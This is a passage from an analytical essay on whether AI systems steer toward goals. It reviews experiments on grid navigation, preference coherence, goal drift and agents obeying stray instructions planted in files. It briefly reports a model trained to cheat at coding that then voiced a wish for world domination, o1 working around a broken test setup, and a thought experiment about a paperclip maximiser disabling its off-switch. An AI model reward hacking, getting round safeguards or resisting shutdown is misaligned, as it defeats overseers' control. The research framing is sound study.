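Given a utility function, we can work out what the paperclip maker will do without supposing that it feels anything. The same calculation explains why it disables its switch in one version of the story and turns itself off in the other. LeCun's suspicion therefore doesn't count against inferring the behaviour from the goal.

The objection is stronger against the choice of goal. The usual paperclip maximiser's only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, for ever. That goal is easy to state, but it resembles a human obsession, and each part of it affects the forecast. If the factory AI's goal covered only today's paperclips, it would have no reason to stop the owner switching it off tomorrow. Gallow warns that if we just think of a few desires and ask whether they favour seizing resources, we are projecting human desires onto an alien mind.

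Sampling goals at random avoids this but introduces other assumptions about how to divide up the possible outcomes and whether training resembles a random draw. Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing has the opposite risk of attributing a human conscience to a machine, which needs justification as much as attributing human ambition does.

So the model shifts some of the anthropomorphism to our choice of utility function. This is still an improvement, because a stated utility function is easier to test than a vague impression that a machine is ambitious. Before predicting that a real factory AI will guard its off-switch, we could offer to replace it with a machine that does its job better and see whether it lets the owner turn it off.

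## The language model on a grid: does it pursue the goal it is given?

The factory AI is imaginary, so we can stipulate its goal. With a real language model, researchers can write a goal into the prompt and check how well that goal predicts the model's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as rows of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal square and # for each wall square. The prompt sets the task of reaching G in as few steps as possible. At each step the model writes some reasoning, then moves one square up, down, left or right.

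The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six densities of wall, ranging from an open room to a maze with no loops. For each combination of width and density, the researchers made ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in all. They used a search program to find the shortest routes, so they could check whether each move followed one.

The experiment showed the model the whole grid because, with hidden squares, it would have been hard to tell whether a model was failing to pursue the goal or had just forgotten where it had been. In early tests with hidden squares, the model walked into walls and retraced its steps for no reason, and even GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, kept heading for known dead ends.

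On average, about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. With no walls it made no mistakes, but in the full mazes only 67 per cent of its moves were optimal. That is still far better than the 25 per cent expected from random moves, because a maze without loops has only one best move from each square. A perfect maximiser would score 100 per cent everywhere, so to predict these results we need to know both the model's goal and how well it plans.

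The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how often the language model reached the goal or how well it moved. The steering model predicts this result, while a habit such as drifting right and down would have failed on many of the altered grids. The swap also shows that the language model is retargetable in roughly Flint's sense, since moving two letters in the prompt gives it a new destination without making it worse at getting there.

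### The useless key

Some of the grids also contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. Another version had a key but no door. A third had two equally short routes to the goal, with a key on one of them, and the researchers compared this with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal | Optimal moves |
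|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Two routes, no key | – | 75.5% | 74.3% |

The steering model fits the first version well. Fetching the key is an instrumental goal, and the language model pursued it every time. When there was no door, the language model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A system that aimed only to reach the goal quickly would have had no reason to go out of its way for the key.

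Even so, the key didn't usually distract the model. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, so only about two moves in a hundred were mistakes in the key's direction, and some of those would have happened by chance. The model still reached the goal in nearly every run, so anyone predicting its behaviour from the goal would almost always have been right about the result but sometimes wrong about the route.

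The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with making progress in games. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt misled it. The prompt explained that keys unlock doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening one, even when the grid had no door. A model that followed this advice without checking for a door would fetch the key while still trying to reach the goal. Removing the advice from the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

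We could also keep the steering model by giving the key a little utility of its own. But if both routes are equally short, a strict maximiser that valued the key at all would always take the key's route, and the language model picked up the key in only about two-thirds of runs. A maximiser that makes random mistakes could fit this figure, as could a language model that already preferred that side of the grid. The extra utility would be more convincing if it predicted something new, such as how long a detour the language model will make for a key.

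Newer and more capable models have a similar weakness. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (*No More, No Less*, 2026) started with 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They moved a necessary piece of information from each task's instructions to somewhere the agent was likely to look, such as a file, and put an irrelevant instruction next to it. This instruction might be to create a marker file or log the session, and following it never interfered with the task.

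| Model | Solved the original tasks | Followed the irrelevant instruction after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 88% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 48% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models at both the original tasks and using the necessary information. It usually did what the user wanted and then did something else. This is a harder case than the key, because the distraction is an instruction, and an agent might reasonably think the user would want it followed. But Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always ignored the distraction while solving almost as many of the original tasks. So we can't predict what else an agent will do along the way just from knowing the task and how capable the agent is. Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against stray instructions, but these often stopped the agents from using the information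 they needed.

### Reading a map out of the model

A model might make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is mistaken about where the goal is. The grid experiments used a probe to find out which. A probe is a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. This one received activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. Repeating this for every square produces a map.

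The maps were about 70 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent at best. They usually marked the goal's true position, but also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, and showed walls only vaguely. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was 39 per cent accurate on grids where the first probe reached 76, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form.

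On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This may be true, but a wrong move can also fit a wrong map by luck, especially on open grids where several moves are equally good. Overall, 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. We would expect the reverse if the model were acting on exactly the decoded map.

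Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, but it was worse at predicting five or more moves. The map's accuracy also fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and the wider grid harder.

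These results show that the activations contain information about the goal's position and some of the route, but not that the model prefers being at the goal. The grid is in the prompt, so a model told to stay away from G would presumably need to represent G's position too. A preference shows up in how the model uses this information, which decoding alone can't reveal.

One way to test whether the model uses information about its own position and the goal's is to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed only in one of these positions, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them in a single layer didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts, but copying them in every layer at once always did. So the information affects the move somewhere in the network, but the researchers haven't found a particular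 part they can adjust to send the model to a different square.

### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looks more closely at how beliefs lead to actions. It uses the same model on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. It estimates the model's beliefs about its position with probes, and its preferences by finding the values of possible states that best explain its moves. It then calculates the belief-action gap, which is the expected value the model loses by not choosing the best move given those beliefs.

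For example, suppose the probe gives a 70 per cent chance that the model is in square X and a 30 per cent chance that it is in square Y. Going up is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, while going right is worth 1 from either. Going up has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.4. With exact information about its position, the model could average 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. The extra 0.3 over going up is the value of that information, and doesn't count as a failure to act on its beliefs.

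After the model reasoned, the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, so its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better. But those beliefs became vaguer, and on states it hadn't been trained on, the probe identified the exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards. Perhaps the model no longer needs a detailed representation of the grid once it has chosen a move. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because, even after reasoning, the fitted preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in new states.

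In three cases, the language model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. A steering model that assumes an agent uses all the information it has would mispredict these moves. But the question may have prompted the language model to work out that the way was blocked, so it may not have had that information when it chose its move.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through, after six changes on average. Of 682 changes of move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of its answers to questions about the grid was correct. We would expect more if the model had been changing its move because it was correcting its picture of the grid.

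The written reasoning had more influence. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had been less than 70 per cent confident in the move it would otherwise have made. Even when it had been at least 95 per cent confident, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. These switches may not show a weakness in the model's steering, because the researchers made it answer straight after the added sentence, so it had no chance to notice the error and recover.

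### Unable, or not trying?

The maps are one way to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does it without looking inside the model. It measures the skills that a task requires one at a time, predicts how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compares this with how well it does:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its skills − random score)

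In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about 10 per cent. The researchers predict its score as follows:

1. Give the model the separate task of estimating one block's height, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add errors drawn at random from that record.
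3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall a tower they would really make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, and the simulation predicts 17. If the model's towers average 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. The calculation doesn't use the height of the best possible tower, so a model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow. Maximum entropy goal-directedness differs because it gives a low score to a mouse that tries hard but can't smell the cheese.

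There were three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. In the third, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks as well.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure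 them again, then built its towers without doing so. Three of its readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, which are too close to rank given measurement errors of about a centimetre.

The researchers tested whether a longer conversation made the models worse at measuring, whatever their goal, by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main problem. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse.

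So if we had forecast these models' towers from their goal and their skills, we would have been too optimistic. This may be because the models had another goal, such as keeping their answers short, which developers often train them to do. If each measurement counts slightly against that goal, it makes sense to measure less when only the order of the blocks matters. The method measures how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model with a competing goal from a careless one. It may also overestimate goal-directedness if the model doesn't try hard when its skills are tested separately, and it works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts.

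Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, made a similar comparison for fifteen newer models. They used each model's scores on seven abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, to predict how well it would plan, choose actions and recover from mistakes while serving bank customers. They based the predictions for one company's models on the pattern among the other companies' models.

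| Model | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | −13.7 |

The predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average of the other companies' models, so knowing a model's abilities helps a little. The gaps between predicted and actual scores were fairly stable when Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, which suggests that they reflect something lasting about each model. This might be how fully the model uses its abilities, or a skill that none of the seven tests measures. The prediction estimates what is typical for a model with those test scores, whereas the tower simulation estimates the best a model could do, so Claude Fable 5 can beat the prediction without exceeding its own abilities.

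A model's behaviour during the tasks predicted how many it would complete better than its abilities did, with an average error of 4.8 points compared with 6.9. This is partly because the measures of behaviour came from the same runs as the results.

### Taking over from a weaker model

All these tests start the model on a fresh task. Since steering means reaching the goal from many starting points, we should also test what happens when things have already gone wrong. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others urged them to reduce emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually shifted towards cutting emissions. The newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for all 30 steps.

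The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, giving them its record and the original instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

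In a longer version, the instructions were to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. Most of the models that took over after the switch recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable shares. But they kept the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought, even though the instructions required them to use the whole budget. A good chess program that takes over a weak player's game looks for the best move in the current position, regardless of how it came about. These models' choices also depended on what the previous model had done, so we would need to know the history as well as the goal and the current state to forecast them.

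## Language models choosing between outcomes: consistent values or noise?

In the grids and the investment fund, the goal came from the prompt. A language model might also have preferences that nobody wrote into a prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for such preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question described two of these outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

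### Fitting a utility function to the answers

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times, put the options in both orders, and recorded how often each outcome won. They then looked for the utilities that best fit these frequencies. In their version, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is

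P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak Φ(1) of the time, or 84 per cent.

The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were better for more capable models. The largest models produced cycles like the fruit trader's in less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes, whereas a model that answered at random would produce them in a quarter.

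Gambles provide a separate check because the utilities are estimated from how often a model picks each outcome, not from its attitude to risk. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an expected-utility maximiser should value an even chance of either at 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles in the same way as to other outcomes. In more capable models, a gamble's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. The same was true when the question didn't state any odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners. For these gambles, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the size of its error was −0.68. This trend across models doesn't show that any of them values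 gambles exactly as the theory requires.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent with scale.

Much of the consistency may simply come from the text the models learned from. The outcomes include receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any model that has learned from human writing will rank those two the same way every time. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because they learned from much the same text. A utility function copied from text could still predict behaviour, but we would need to check that it does.

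### No way to say "neither"

One critic thought the question was ambiguous, because it described the options as "observations" and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred. This could mean which piece of news would be more welcome. Doctors save people from terminal illnesses all the time, so hearing about one more tells you little new about the world, whereas a stranger handing you $30 is a pleasant surprise. On this reading, someone could pick the $30 without valuing it more than a life.

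The critic also found that GPT-4o-mini's answer depended on the order of the options. The model had chosen the $30, but when the critic swapped the two options, it chose to save the life with a probability of 99.999 per cent. It was strongly biased toward one position in the order on every question the critic tried.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that always picking the same letter, whichever outcome it labels, is how a model expresses indifference when the question has no option for it. A person with no preference might also tick the first box every time. When unsure, GPT-4o tended to choose A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Counting these answers as ties makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting the held-out answers.

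This is a good reason to average over both orders, but weaker evidence of indifference. Averaging removes an influence that has nothing to do with the outcomes, so it should improve the fit whatever caused the bias. A tie could also reflect a gap in the model's preferences rather than indifference, like the gap Thornley's agent has between Lisbon and Oslo.

### Better options and different settings

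Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested how models' choices change when an option improves. They prepared seven versions of 100 of the original outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model picks the fourth version over some alternative half the time, it should pick the fifth over that same alternative at least half the time.

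On average, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step series never went down. Across the 16 model configurations, the share ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model, which had no training as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the researchers asked the models directly which of two versions was better, their answers matched the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time. So the models usually identified the better version, but their choices between that version and something else didn't always reflect the improvement.

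The results also cast doubt on the claim that consistency grows with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1. Within this family, reasoning helped more than size did, raising the smallest version's score from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

The test is strict, though, because a series fails even if the model's rate of choosing the option drops only from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step. On average, a curve that never falls could explain about 93 per cent of the variation. The test is lenient in another way, since a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all will pass. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curves were unusually flat, so its high score may partly reflect this.

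The setting also affects which outcomes a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put pages of software logs before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the model's task instead. Their five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

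The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another also changed, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

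Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post, for example, may just pick whichever option makes a better post. Either way, forecasters can expect a model to rank saving a life above receiving money in most settings, but they can't take an exact exchange rate from one setting and use it in another.

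### From choosing to doing

Steering requires a model to act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, and asking it to choose between A and B doesn't test this. Mazeika and colleagues came closest when they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they only had to say what they would do.

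Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave models a chance to work for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to enter a competition with an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes at stake.

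| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and it wasn't significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for effort made a significant difference in 25 of them, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement.

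A perfect maximiser might also have scored 50 per cent in the first comparison. For three of the four kinds of outcome, both prizes were lives saved, and if effort has no downside, a maximiser will do its best for either. The comparison with a competition that had no stated prize is more telling, because the high-ranked prizes produced no better work even though there was room for improvement. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a shorter account of the experiment, even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not improve the work.

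Readers of that account suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the models did write worse when the same kind of prompt named a harmful cause, and that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the models may have reacted to the harmful wording without considering whether the sponsor was real. Suspicion therefore remains a possible explanation, though there is little direct evidence for it.

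Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we shouldn't take consistent choices as evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere. They cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games, where models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than their moves implied.

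The evidence is better for preferences about what to do next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Nearly all the models preferred questions like those they write about when left to themselves over questions from real people.

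Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. But when Wang's group left out the models most biased by the order of the options, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions, and for office tasks it was a statistically insignificant −0.25. The group prefers the results for all the models, because a cycle is inconsistent whatever causes it.

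Even so, these preferences are about the model's own activities. A model that avoids making alphabetical lists may not care whether anyone else makes them. Byrnes distinguished such preferences from preferences about future states, and only preferences about future states support a forecast of where the world will end up.

### Systematic errors and random ones

A system can miss its target in the same way every time, as it would if it were pursuing something else, or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error becomes more important as models improve and tasks get longer. They used a standard statistical formula:

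error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

In their coding experiments, the outcomes were the results of unit tests, small automatic checks that code either passes or fails. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the target is 1. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Here are three imaginary agents on a task with two tests.

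| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test and fails the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test 90 per cent of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, with most questions attempted at least 30 times. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty can't fully explain this, although harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half, errors in the longer half were more random, though accuracy was about the same. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time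 to one question about being disconnected.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions became slightly more random, although this last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as we would expect, but an agent can't average over several attempts when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a file.

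Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser by predicting its next step. The optimiser was a program that moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with four variables, much like Flint's program for the square root of two. The researchers then started each network from 4,096 different points and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, meaning that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

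The conclusion is that when advanced AI fails at a complex task, we should expect the failure to resemble an industrial accident more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This would make the steering model less useful for forecasting failures, but there are several reasons for caution.

Error-incoherence measures the share of the error that is random, so a system with very little error can still have high error-incoherence. The third agent in the table, for example, has the highest error-incoherence and is also by far the best at reaching the target. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it goes up automatically as an agent improves. This makes the results for larger models harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain the result for reasoning length, because models did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest.

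Bias also doesn't always indicate a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry. Conversely, an agent that cared only about finishing quickly might pass the tests on some attempts and fail them on others. Its errors would look random to someone scoring the tests, even though it was pursuing speed every time.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think developers had trained the models to do roughly what they intended. People who fear misaligned AI have in mind cases where developers reward the wrong thing. In those cases, Hägele and colleagues worry that the resulting systematic error would come to dominate as other kinds of error shrink.

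The imitation experiment is also limited because it trained the networks only on correct steps, which gave them no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. Training that grades the final result, which Yudkowsky relied on in his argument about the fruit trader, would penalise scatter directly. Hägele and colleagues argue more generally that making a model into an optimiser takes considerable effort, because optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. Developers have managed to train systems that write good English, though these are also a vanishingly small fraction.

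The results for reasoning length seem the most secure, at least for these 2025 models. They suggest that small errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, so we may overestimate how well a model steers on long tasks if we judge it by its success on short ones.

### A character learned from text

The most developed rival to the steering model starts from how developers train language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is rather like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing, so we predict what the assistant will do by asking what such a character would do. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the assistant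 in human terms, which the forecasts about the paperclip maximiser did not do.

Some behaviour is much easier to explain as a model playing a character than as a model pursuing an outcome. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once promised the company's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. It is hard to think of an outcome Claude could have been trying to bring about by saying this, but a helpful office colleague might say it. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a summary of the same account, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to express a desire for world domination. The explanation is that cheating suggests a malicious character, and the model then takes on that character's other traits.

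A result from Mazeika and colleagues also fits this account. They told a model that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its choices. The utilities fitted when it played Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. A single network can therefore produce very different utility functions, depending on whom it is playing.

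The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when we change something.

| Change | If the model steers toward outcomes | If the model plays a character |
|---|---|---|
| New role, same outcomes at stake | Little change | Behaviour follows the role |
| Higher stakes, same role | More effort, if it would help | Whatever effort that character would make |
| Training it to cheat at coding | More cheating where it serves the goal | Other traits of a dishonest person |
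| More stories about well-behaved AIs in its training text | No change unless its goal changes | Better behaviour |
| Switching it off for a better replacement | It accepts, if the replacement serves its goal | It reacts as such a character would |

The writing competition tested the accounts in the first two rows. Telling a model that it was "world-class" improved its work, but offering it a preferred outcome didn't, which fits the character account better. However, we would expect a kind and conscientious character to try harder when 1,000 lives were at stake, so neither account fits the result well.

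The character account also has difficulty explaining an aversion to tedious work, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, conflicts with the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Defenders of the account could answer that human-like characters get bored. But if the character can be diligent or bored as the evidence requires, the account has the same weakness as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. To test it, we have to describe the character before we see what the model does.

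A character can also have goals. If a model plays a chess champion well enough, we can predict that it will try to win, and the steering model will work while it stays in that role. The forum version of *The persona selection model* leaves open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant character. If there are none, developers could change what the model pursues by changing the character. Otherwise, asking the Assistant about its goals might not reveal what the rest of the model is steering toward.

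## AI agents on long tasks: what they do when blocked

An agent that works alone for hours on a software project has to recover from many setbacks, unlike a model that only has to choose between A and B. Programs crash and files go missing, and if the agent still finishes, it must have found another way to the same result. Long tasks should therefore show steering more clearly than the grids and questionnaires did.

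### Wanting without feelings

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the connection between long tasks and steering is almost a tautology. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting is close to what we have been calling steering, and it doesn't depend on how the machine works inside.

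Some people said that language models had turned out not to want much, and asked when those who had expected goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, and that he would be extremely surprised if models became good at them without also coming to want more.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with more emphasis on training. They argue that if developers reward an AI for succeeding at hard tasks, they strengthen whatever made it keep going, and it comes to act as if it wants to succeed. One of their examples is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. During a hacking test, a setup mistake left o1's target switched off, but the model found a way around the mistake and got the answer.

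Critics of Soares's essay thought this kind of persistence could be confined to a task. One imagined repeatedly telling a language model what had just gone wrong, asking it how to reach some result, and having equipment carry out its answers. The system would get past obstacles, but the critic didn't think the model itself would want the result. Another compared such a model to a short-sighted employee whose manager worries about the long term. A defender of Soares replied that an AI that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still want something. Whether people can control what it wants is a separate question.

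The critics seem right that an agent can be persistent without ambitions that outlast its task. But a goal that ends with the task doesn't limit what the agent does to reach it. Unlike a chess program, an agent with access to a computer can treat a security barrier as one more obstacle.

### Twenty-seven hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

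Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. With a one-hour horizon, its chance of finishing a 27-hour task is one half to the power of 27, or about 1 in 134 million. For that chance to reach a half, the model's chance of failing in each hour would have to fall to about 2.5 per cent. It could achieve this by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from the ones it makes. Only recovery is evidence of steering, and we can't tell from the time horizon which of the two improved.

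The constant failure rate is also a simplification. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, though difficulty rises steadily with length after that.

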